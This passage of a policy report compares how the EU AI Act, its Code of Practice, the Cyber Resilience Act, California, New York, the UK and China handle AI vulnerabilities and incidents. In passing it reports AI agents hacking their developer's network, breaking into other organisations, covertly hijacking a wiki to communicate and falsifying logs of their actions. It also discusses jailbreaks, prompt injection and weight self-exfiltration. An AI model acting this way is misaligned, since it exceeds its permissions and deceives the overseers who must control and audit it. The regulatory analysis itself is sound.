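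A second argument relies on the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which treat development after a model's main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an internal model shares that training run with a released one, the two may legally be a single model. OpenAI says another internal model, which attacked its own network on 19 July, comes from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. Astra's later release could therefore bring a model like this within the rules, though perhaps only after the attack. The argument would not cover a model with no released model in its family.

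The third argument comes from the Code, whose signatories accept that they should manage risks during development too. Its five-day deadline covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage, which could easily happen before release. But the Code applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and it cannot give the Commission power to fine a company for something outside the Act.

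The exclusion therefore leaves a real gap for models that share nothing with a released model, and a much narrower gap for variants of a product. Legislators could close it by making the duty to report depend on the harm. When a developer's model breaks into someone else's computers, the consequences already extend outside the laboratory, and a short report would not slow the developer's research much.

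The Commission's strongest powers are also poorly suited to internal models. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the market, but none of these measures would remove a model that exists only on its developer's own computers.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in 2026. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the possibility of recalls.

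That month Regnier also confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on a separate case, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. He would not say when OpenAI filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, so the filing date would show how long OpenAI took to report it. OpenAI was willing to report this incident even though it seems to have done much less harm than the Hugging Face break-in.

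In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

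Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies models that escape from testing as the main difficulty.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, and on 6 December the Commission was still assessing their answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. An investigation could establish when OpenAI notified the AI Office and which of the models were on the EU market at the time.

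## What the EU Code of Practice requires in writing

Signatories file incident reports only after serious harm, which most weaknesses never cause. A regulator has to learn about the rest from the Code's other documents: a Framework covering all of a signatory's models, a Model Report on each model, files the signatory keeps available for inspection, and public summaries. None of these is a list of vulnerabilities, and a minor jailbreak may not appear in any of them, though a severe one may lead to changes in several.

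### The documents and their deadlines

The table follows the European Commission's text of the Code. "Release" here means placing a model on the EU market, and a document is "confirmed" once it has the approvals the company's own rules require.

| Document | Contents on vulnerabilities | Who sees it | When it is due | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Measures 1.1–1.4) | General methods for assessing and reducing risk; no individual flaws | AI Office, without redactions | Confirmed within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release; with the AI Office five business days after confirmation | No period set |
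| Model Report (7.1–7.7) | Test results, all safeguards, the limitations of safety mitigations, the Security Goal | AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them | By release; updates within five business days of confirmation | No period set |
| Incident reports (9.1–9.4) | Causes of a serious incident, including safeguards that failed | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Two to 15 days for the initial report | Five years |
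| Inspection files: detailed descriptions (10.1) | The model's architecture, its place in larger systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations | AI Office, on request | Always up to date | Ten years after release |
| Inspection files: processes and decisions (10.1) | Processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk, and reasons for choosing particular methods | AI Office, on request | Compiled when the AI Office asks | No period set |
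| Public summaries (10.2) | High-level results and safeguards, without details that would help attackers | Anyone | No deadline | No period set |

Both of the Framework's deadlines apply, so a company must meet the earlier one. Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 June 2027 and plans a release on 1 July. It must confirm its Framework by 17 June and give it to the AI Office by 24 June, but the Model Report is not due until 1 July. The AI Office therefore has a week before release to read the general plan, but may have no time to read about the model itself.

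A signatory can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, but it need not fully describe the safeguards. The AI Office could therefore have the company's conclusion without much of the evidence for it for up to three weeks after a release.

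### The Framework

The Framework sets out in advance how a signatory will judge and reduce systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1 it must include:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run lighter tests, and why it chose them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, usually tiers of capability;
- the safety and security mitigations that each tier calls for;
- estimates of when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far;
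- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed;
- who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk;
- how the company updates the Framework.

The tiers largely determine how much a jailbreak matters. Suppose a company's second tier covers models that could help a novice make a known pathogen, and its Framework requires a robust filter at that tier. A jailbreak that defeats the filter removes a safeguard the company considers necessary. On a first-tier model, the same jailbreak may only give users information they could find with a search engine.

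Measure 1.1 also calls for a "high-level description" of the company's processes and measures. In its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, METR interprets this phrase as covering Commitments 2 to 6, which range from identifying risks to protecting model weights. On that interpretation, a Framework would be incomplete if it didn't describe how the company keeps its safeguards robust against jailbreaks.

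Signatories must review the Framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the Framework or their adherence to it is no longer adequate. One example the Code gives is a safeguard becoming much less effective. The review must list every instance in which the company did not follow its Framework, with reasons. For example, a company that promised to assess severe jailbreaks within three days but took three weeks would have to report that. Under Measure 1.4, however, companies have to send the AI Office only the Framework and its updates. The Office might see the reported lapse only if it asked for the review or if the lapse led to an update, which must come with a log of what changed and why.

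### The Model Report

Measures 7.1 and 7.2 require the Model Report for a particular model to include, among other things, a description of each version on sale or in use, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and a detailed justification for accepting the model's systemic risks. The signatory must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail.

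That list is probably the most useful part of the report for dealing with jailbreaks, because a company can use it to decide before release how bad a jailbreak has to be to meet one of the conditions. Staff can check a condition such as "someone demonstrates a jailbreak that gets answers to most of our forbidden biology questions", but "our safeguards stop being effective" is too vague to be much use to them.

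Under Measure 7.3, which covers the evidence, the signatory must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. Suppose it estimates the yearly chance of a successful biological attack at 0.1% with safeguards and 2% without. The case for safety then depends heavily on the safeguards, so a jailbreak that defeats them is serious. If the figures were 0.1% and 0.12%, the same jailbreak would matter far less.

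The report must also contain all evaluation results that help explain the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will rarely show an uncommon failure. If a jailbreak succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance that five random attempts include a success is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

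#### Safety mitigations

The signatory must describe every safety mitigation in place, such as filters and training to refuse. It must also describe how these mitigations meet the robustness standard in Measure 5.1, and their limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

A useful entry on a biology filter would state how long experts needed to get past it, which languages and subjects they tried, and which products run without it. The Code does not require that much detail. Writing only that no filter is perfect would describe a limitation but would not help the AI Office judge the risk. The Code does not require a list of known jailbreaks either, but a company could hardly describe a filter's limitations honestly without mentioning a universal jailbreak that still works.

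#### Security mitigations

The entry on security starts with the Security Goal, which identifies the attackers that the signatory intends to stop. The signatory must then describe all its security mitigations and explain how they meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's study of weight security. It must also justify any substitutes for the default measures in Appendix 4.

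For example, a company might isolate the servers that hold its weights instead of limiting how fast data can leave them. It would have to show that isolation achieves the same objective, which is to reduce the risk that someone copies the weights out.

Signatories must describe the limitations of their safety mitigations, but not of their security mitigations. A company could list its alerts for unauthorised copying without mentioning that they cover only half its machines, although it would then struggle to explain how the alerts meet the goal. The AI Office might learn of the gap from an outside security review, because Measure 7.4 requires signatories to include any available review, as far as confidentiality allows.

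Measure 7.3 also requires the signatory to describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and what new safeguards it plans for that period. A weakness that the company expects to fix by retraining could appear in that description.

### Who is responsible

Someone has to decide whether a jailbreak makes a model's risks unacceptable. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities, which can go to job titles or committees without naming individuals. A signatory is presumed to meet Measure 8.1 if it follows the arrangement in the table below, as appropriate for its models' risks. The last column applies it to a severe jailbreak.

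| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Likely part in handling a severe jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | Checks that the company has a working process for severe flaws |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products, and managers under them | Decide whether to restrict the model, and lead the repair |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Assesses the risk and questions the owners' decision |
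| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Reports to the board on whether the process was adequate |

This arrangement gives the main decision to people who have a commercial reason to keep the model on sale. That is defensible, because a head of product can switch off a feature within hours and a risk officer often can't. But it works only if the risk officer has the means to object, so Measure 8.2 requires appropriate staff, money, information and computing power for everyone with a responsibility. A risk officer needs to see jailbreak reports and have the computing power to test them.

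Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include staff feeling able to challenge decisions and signatories not retaliating against employees who tell the authorities about well-founded concerns over systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) appeared in October, 15 months after the Code. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. It states that providers must describe the allocation of responsibilities in their Frameworks. The report does not amend the Code, but the Code requires signatories to interpret its terms in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If the report counts as such guidance,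 a signatory that departs from the checklist should be ready to explain why.

### What forces an update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. Examples in the Code include a condition listed in the report coming true, a material change in the model's abilities or uses, and new evidence suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. A serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one may also be enough. A jailbreak of a rival's model could therefore require an update if the signatory learns of it.

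The signatory must reassess the risks in full before it completes the update. The Code sets no fixed deadline for the update, only "a reasonable amount of time" after the signatory becomes aware of the problem.

A stricter rule applies when the company's own deliberate change to a model makes the update necessary. The company must then finish the reassessment and the update before it releases the change. This makes sense when a company wants to give its model powerful new tools, but it could do harm if it applied to every repair, because a jailbreak would stay open while staff reassessed the model with the filter meant to block it. The better reading is that the jailbreak, not the filter, makes the update necessary, so the company can install the filter at once. Retraining that fixes a jailbreak but also makes the model materially more capable should wait for the reassessment and the update.

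For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip this regular update if:

- the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what its surroundings let it do have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk.

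The exception for unchanged models is risky because attackers improve even when the model doesn't change. A filter that took experts 40 hours to beat in January may take two hours in July. The signatory would still have to update the report if it had reasonable grounds to think the report's reasoning no longer held, but it would not have to check on a schedule.

### One jailbreak on paper

Suppose a signatory hosts a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, and relies on a filter to prevent this. According to its Model Report, the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds if someone demonstrates a jailbreak that gets the model to answer most of ten forbidden biology questions. The events below are invented, but the document changes follow the Code.

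| Date in 2027 | What happens | What changes on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | An outsider emails a prompt that gets answers to eight of the ten questions | No document under the Code; staff open a ticket in the company's own system |
| 3 March | Staff repeat the attack and rate it as severe | Inspection files: the decision on severity. The company now has grounds to update the Model Report |
| 4 March | The head of product limits detailed biology answers to vetted users | Inspection files: the decision, and the limit as a new safety mitigation |
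| 18 March | A new filter blocks the prompt and nearly all the variations that testers try, and engineers install it | Inspection files: the test results and the description of the filter |
| 6 April | The company finishes a full reassessment and confirms a new Model Report | Model Report: test results, safeguards, limitations, safety margin and a log of changes |
| 13 April | The AI Office must have the new report by the end of this day | Public summary, if an update is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

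The AI Office may not hear of the jailbreak until 13 April, six weeks after the outsider's email and almost four weeks after the fix. If someone had used the answers to cause serious harm, the much shorter deadlines for incident reports would have applied.

The jailbreak also gives the company grounds to review its Framework, because a safeguard was much less effective than the company thought. If the company finds that the filter was weak but the tiers and required mitigations are sound, the Framework stays the same. If it concludes that models this capable need two independent filters, it must change the Framework and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming that version.

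The wording of the new Model Report will show how seriously the company took the episode. A useful entry would state that a single prompt defeated the old filter, how long the flaw had probably existed, and how often the variations still succeed. Writing only that the company "improved its biology filter" would be true but less useful. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, so the company can't justify leaving out these details by citing the danger of publishing them.

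If the prompt only makes the chatbot swear, it creates no systemic risk, so the company can fix or ignore it without changing any document under the Code. A biology jailbreak that takes an expert 60 hours and unlocks only textbook facts probably falls within the safety margin, so the Model Report need not change straight away. Staff might add a few examples to the filter's training data, but the existing description of the filter would still be accurate.

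Small flaws can add up, however. Suppose a company considers its model's risk acceptable if at most 5% of determined attackers can get past the safeguards. The model has eight open jailbreaks, each letting through a different 1% of those attackers. None exceeds the limit alone, but together they let through 8%. Staff who assess each jailbreak separately could conclude every time that the Model Report needs no update.

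### Gaps in the text

The Code requires companies to keep a register of every stored copy of unreleased weights, but not of vulnerabilities. To find out how many severe jailbreaks were reported to a company in a year, and how long each went unfixed, an inspector would have to piece together decisions, test results and whatever was in the company's own ticket system. The Code also lets companies wait to compile their records of processes and decisions until the AI Office asks for them, which saves work but makes it easier to lose track of a flaw.

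A register would need only a short internal entry for each flaw that bears on a systemic risk, with the date of the report, the versions affected, the severity, the decision, the repair and the result of retesting. Counting every report would produce a long record of trivial ones. A list of unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to attackers, but companies that run bug bounties already hold much of this information and have to protect it. The register would also make the eight small jailbreaks above much easier to notice.

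The files that signatories must keep for ten years include a detailed description of safety mitigations, but not of security mitigations. This may be because the list of required files, in Measure 10.1, follows the AI Act's documentation rules. In the Code's transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) assigns to that measure the documentation that Annex XI, Section 2 of the Act requires for systemic-risk models.

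Measure 10.1 separately requires signatories to keep track of how they assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their "key decisions". This almost certainly covers security mitigations, since the Code's glossary counts them among systemic risk mitigations. The duty is weaker, however, because it does not require a detailed description, and the ten-year period, which appears before it in the text, seems to apply only to the detailed descriptions. A company that discovered in 2033 that someone had copied its weights in 2027 might no longer have a record of how it was protecting them at the time. The old Model Report would describe those protections, but the Code sets no retention period for old versions.

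"Key decisions" has no definition either. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers make consequential choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, yet do not have to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The argument is slightly overstated for signatories, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and must keep track of key decisions for the AI Office. But a company could regard the release as the key decision and the end of testing as routine, and the AI Office would then have to know what to ask for. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, so a common understanding has had little time to develop.

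*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, identifies a similar problem. It finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and what they tell the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and outsiders can see little of how they escalate findings and respond to them. In the invented example, the AI Office would receive the most informative records only if it asked for them. Those records date from 3 and 4 March, when staff rated the jailbreak and the head of product acted.

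GovAI also notes that evaluations pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users more access than the public. The restriction of 4 March would create such a programme. A careful Model Report would then also assess the risk from vetted users, because one of them might be dishonest or lose control of their account.

The public receives the least information, because signatories must publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code does not specify who decides what is necessary. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information, as well as details whose publication would weaken a safeguard. They need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If that is true of all their models, they need not publish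 a summary of the Framework either.

### How OpenAI's published framework compares

OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. OpenAI describes the document as the public summary of its Framework under the Code, so anything missing from it may appear in the full version that the AI Office holds.

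| What a Framework must contain | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Points for lighter tests, with reasons | Two possible points: the release of an updated model, and signs that a model's risk has materially changed. No reasons |
| Measurable tiers for each of the four risks that the Code specifies | Three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. None for harmful manipulation |
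| Mitigations for each tier | A general account, not divided by tier |
| Estimates of when models will reach a higher tier | None |
| Influence of outsiders on decisions to proceed | OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, including on whether a proposed release is safe |
| Allocation of responsibilities | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to its separate Preparedness Framework |
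| How the Framework changes | Who may propose changes, which boards review material ones, a yearly assessment, and a published log of changes within 30 days |

OpenAI does best on updating the document. It promises to publish a log of material changes within 30 days, while the Code sets no deadline for publication.

It is harder to defend the missing tiers for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort what large numbers of people believe or do. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may well be right, but Measure 4.1 lets signatories use other criteria in place of tiers only for risks that the Code does not specify, and the Code specifies harmful manipulation. Either the full Framework contains tiers for manipulation or OpenAI is not following the measure.

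It is less clear whether OpenAI should have included a Security Goal. The company lists protections under headings that closely match Appendix 4, but does not identify the attackers those protections are meant to stop. The Code explicitly requires the goal only in the Model Report, but under METR's broader reading of Measure 1.1, the full Framework should describe it too.

Two of OpenAI's lighter-test points would also seem few compared with METR's template, which suggests testing at every doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, and before new teams get access or the model gets new tools. METR does not present its template as a recommendation, and the Code sets no minimum number of testing points. But a model can become much more dangerous between releases, while only the developer's staff are using it.

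OpenAI's wording on Model Reports differs from the Code's in a way that could affect how soon the AI Office hears about a jailbreak. OpenAI commits to "determine whether to update" the reports on its most capable models every six months, whereas the Code requires an updated report unless an exception applies. OpenAI would skip the update if a model's capabilities had not "materially" changed. The Code's exception omits "materially" and also requires that the model's tendencies and surroundings, such as the tools it can use, have not changed. If OpenAI connected an unchanged model to customers' email accounts, which would give prompt injection a new target, the Code's wording should lead to a regular update, but OpenAI's might not.

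## What other laws and codes require

The EU's Code covers models, but most people use models inside products, which other laws regulate whether or not the developer has signed the Code. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw that attackers are using. California and New York regulate developers of the most capable models but require reports of far fewer events. The UK's code and US guidance are voluntary, while China requires companies to report even flaws that nobody has exploited.

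### When the Cyber Resilience Act reaches an AI product

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that connects to a device or network, plus any remote processing the product depends on. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on which software this includes. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app installed on a user's phone is covered, but a service available only through a web browser generally is not. A chatbot's desktop app can therefore be covered even if its browser version is not.

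An installed app also brings some of the developer's servers under the CRA. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, counts remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software's design and the product would lose one of its functions without that processing. The hosted model behind a developer's own app is therefore probably part of the product. If another company builds an app on a rented model, the model probably isn't part of that product, because the CRA leaves out cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The app's maker must still secure the app, even though it cannot retrain the model, which is the least predictable component the app relies on.

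Browser-only services still face some regulation. A separate EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers and requires them to report significant incidents.

It is less clear which weaknesses in a model count as vulnerabilities under the CRA. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and an earlier EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include actions that harm "other persons", so a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon could arguably qualify. But the CRA's security requirements are mostly about protecting data and functions, and a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A prompt injection that sends a user's invoices to a stranger fits these provisions well, while a jailbreak fits them poorly, much as it does the CVE catalogue.

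### Records and repairs under the CRA

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to document the vulnerabilities they learn of and any relevant information from outsiders, in proportion to the risk. This is close to a register of vulnerabilities, which the Code does not require, but it covers products and not models as such.

Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It must include at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the product uses directly. If someone finds a flaw in PyTorch, a company with accurate lists can quickly see which of its products contain PyTorch. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list, but authorities can request it. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity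 of Products* (2026), the lists serve only to help handle vulnerabilities.

The CRA defines a component as software or hardware and does not mention models or training data. A manufacturer might therefore list every library in an email agent and omit the model. That would be a serious gap, because staff investigating a prompt injection need to know which version of the model the agent was using.

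Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", taking the risk into account, and must normally provide security updates for free. The duty lasts for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions may limit fixes to the latest one if users can move to it at no extra cost.

A harder requirement for AI companies to meet is that products must go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This rule applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. Without these limits, the rule would keep all email agents off the market, because every developer of one knows that prompt injection sometimes works. A company could argue that holding every message to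 a new recipient for approval makes prompt injection much less useful to an attacker.

That argument is plausible for an agent with narrow permissions, but weaker for one that reads emails from strangers, opens private files and sends messages without asking. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer that cannot adequately address a risk may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The guidance also measures risk against the legal standard rather than the company's own tolerance, so a company cannot justify a dangerous feature by its commercial value.

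### The 24-hour clock

The reporting duty started on 11 September 2026. It covers products already on the market, including those whose support period has ended. For an actively exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send:

1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, listing the EU countries where it knows the product is available;
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the manufacturer and users can do about it;
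3. a final report within 14 days of a "corrective or mitigating measure" becoming available, covering the flaw's severity and impact, the fix and anything known about the attacker.

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the second notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the CRA sets no deadline in hours for this.

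Reports go through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company files once, and the report normally reaches ENISA and one national incident response team at the same time. That team passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. The team can delay passing it on for security reasons, for example while a finder and a manufacturer are still coordinating disclosure. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, the platform does not yet accept voluntary reports of flaws that nobody has exploited.

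The deadline for the final report suits ordinary software better than prompt injection. To address a prompt injection vulnerability, a developer might add an approval step after two days and retrain the model two months later. Because a mitigating measure is enough to start the 14-day period, the final report would probably be due long before the retraining.

Deciding when a company "becomes aware" is also difficult. Orrick reports that the guidance ties the phrase to existing EU guidelines on personal data breaches, which require a reasonable degree of certainty. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, just as an internal discovery can. A researcher's demonstration does not start it, because the researcher is not a malicious actor. An AI developer that finds a successful injection in its logs may therefore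 need to work out who sent it before it knows whether the 24-hour deadline applies.

A manufacturer that uses someone else's component has to report a flaw in it only if attackers have exploited that flaw in the manufacturer's own product. Without this limit, one flaw in a popular library could produce thousands of identical reports.

The CRA allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The reporting duty takes effect before 11 December 2027, but the article on fines does not, so a company that misses a reporting deadline before that date appears to face no fine under the CRA.

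### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act has separate security rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must guard against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. They must describe their cybersecurity measures in technical documentation and keep it for ten years.

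These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Providers will then have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

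Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The provider must still prove accuracy and robustness. A hiring tool could have well-protected servers and up-to-date libraries but still fail Article 15 because it ranks applicants inconsistently.

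The shortcut becomes available on 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk rules start. A company launching a high-risk system during those nine days would have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, defined as having yearly revenue above $500 million.

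A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model. The state's Office of Emergency Services must receive summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months by default. Developers may remove sensitive details from the published documents but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

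SB 53 has no general duty to report vulnerabilities. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
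- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The theft of a leading model's weights could fall outside the first category, because the theft itself injures nobody. The EU's Code requires developers to report the same theft within five days. That rule is better because an early report gives authorities time to prepare for misuse.

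SB 53 is stronger on unreleased models because it defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, so a developer cannot avoid the law by keeping a model off the market. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents falsified some records of their actions. OpenAI could argue that the falsification did not show materially greater catastrophic risk, but it could not rely on an exclusion for pre-market research, as it might in the EU.

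New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought its scope and required documents close to those of California's law. The main difference is that developers will have to report critical safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

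A company with yearly revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million under the CRA. The state fines are much smaller, but a developer that breaks its own published framework also risks its reputation and gives claimants useful evidence.

An act of Congress or a court ruling could still override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of the state's rule.

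### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles for developers, "system operators" that deploy AI, and those who control its data. To follow the code, developers must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, keep an inventory of their assets and maintain an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. The code also recommends that they log changes to system prompts, which would help staff work out when a weakness appeared.

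Its most useful provision for AI is 3.2, which covers threats that a developer cannot resolve. The developer shall tell system operators about them, and operators shall tell their users. The message should describe the risk, its possible effects and what the recipient can do. None of the other regimes compared here deals so directly with weaknesses that have no complete fix.

Suppose a developer finds that one hidden instruction in 500 still gets through its defences. It could give operators this figure, warn that agents with access to both email and private files are most exposed, and recommend holding messages to new recipients. A hospital could then decide to keep its agent away from patient records. Without the warning, the hospital might assume the developer had solved the problem.

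A warning sent to thousands of operators and all their users will also reach attackers, but under provision 3.2 it needs to describe only risks, effects and precautions, not the wording of an attack. The provision does not specify how soon the developer must send the warning. A developer that learns of a new jailbreak could reasonably warn operators about its effect immediately and withhold the type of jailbreak until it has a filter.

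The UK government always intended the code to become an international standard. In January 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation, announced EN 304 223, a standard based on the code that keeps its 13 principles. Following the standard does not by itself create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The standard is more likely to bind developers through contracts, if a bank or government department makes it a condition of buying an AI system. A developer that then ignored provision 3.2 could be in breach of contract, even though no regulator could fine it under the code.

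### US guidance and China's reporting rules

NIST's SP 800-218A is voluntary guidance that adapts the institute's general advice on secure software to generative AI. It covers finding vulnerabilities, ranking and fixing them, and analysing their causes to prevent similar ones. It sets no reporting deadline or fine, though customers' contracts can require developers to follow it.

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, are much stricter. A company that provides such products in China must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. It must keep records of the reports it receives for at least six months. Companies that break the rules can be penalized under China's Cybersecurity Law.

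The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. A researcher in China could therefore tell an American developer about a flaw in its product, but could not send the details to a foreign clearinghouse such as the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a network product vulnerability, so a cautious researcher has another reason to stay silent.

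Early reporting can help a government warn other companies, but it also gives the government details of unfixed flaws, which its own hackers could use or a thief could steal. The CRA creates less of this risk because it requires reports only of flaws that attackers already know about.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who it covers | What they must write down | What they must report, and how fast | Maximum penalty |
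|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products sold in the EU, including installed AI apps | From December 2027: risk assessment, known vulnerabilities, component list, disclosure policy | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents: 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, apparently from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 and related rules | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation, including cybersecurity measures | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
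| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Public framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risk | Critical safety incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Broadly the same developers, from January 2027 | Broadly the same documents | Critical safety incidents: 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
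| UK code and EN 304 223 | Any developer or operator that chooses to follow them | Audit trail, asset inventory, disclosure policy | Unresolved threats, to operators and users; no deadline | None |
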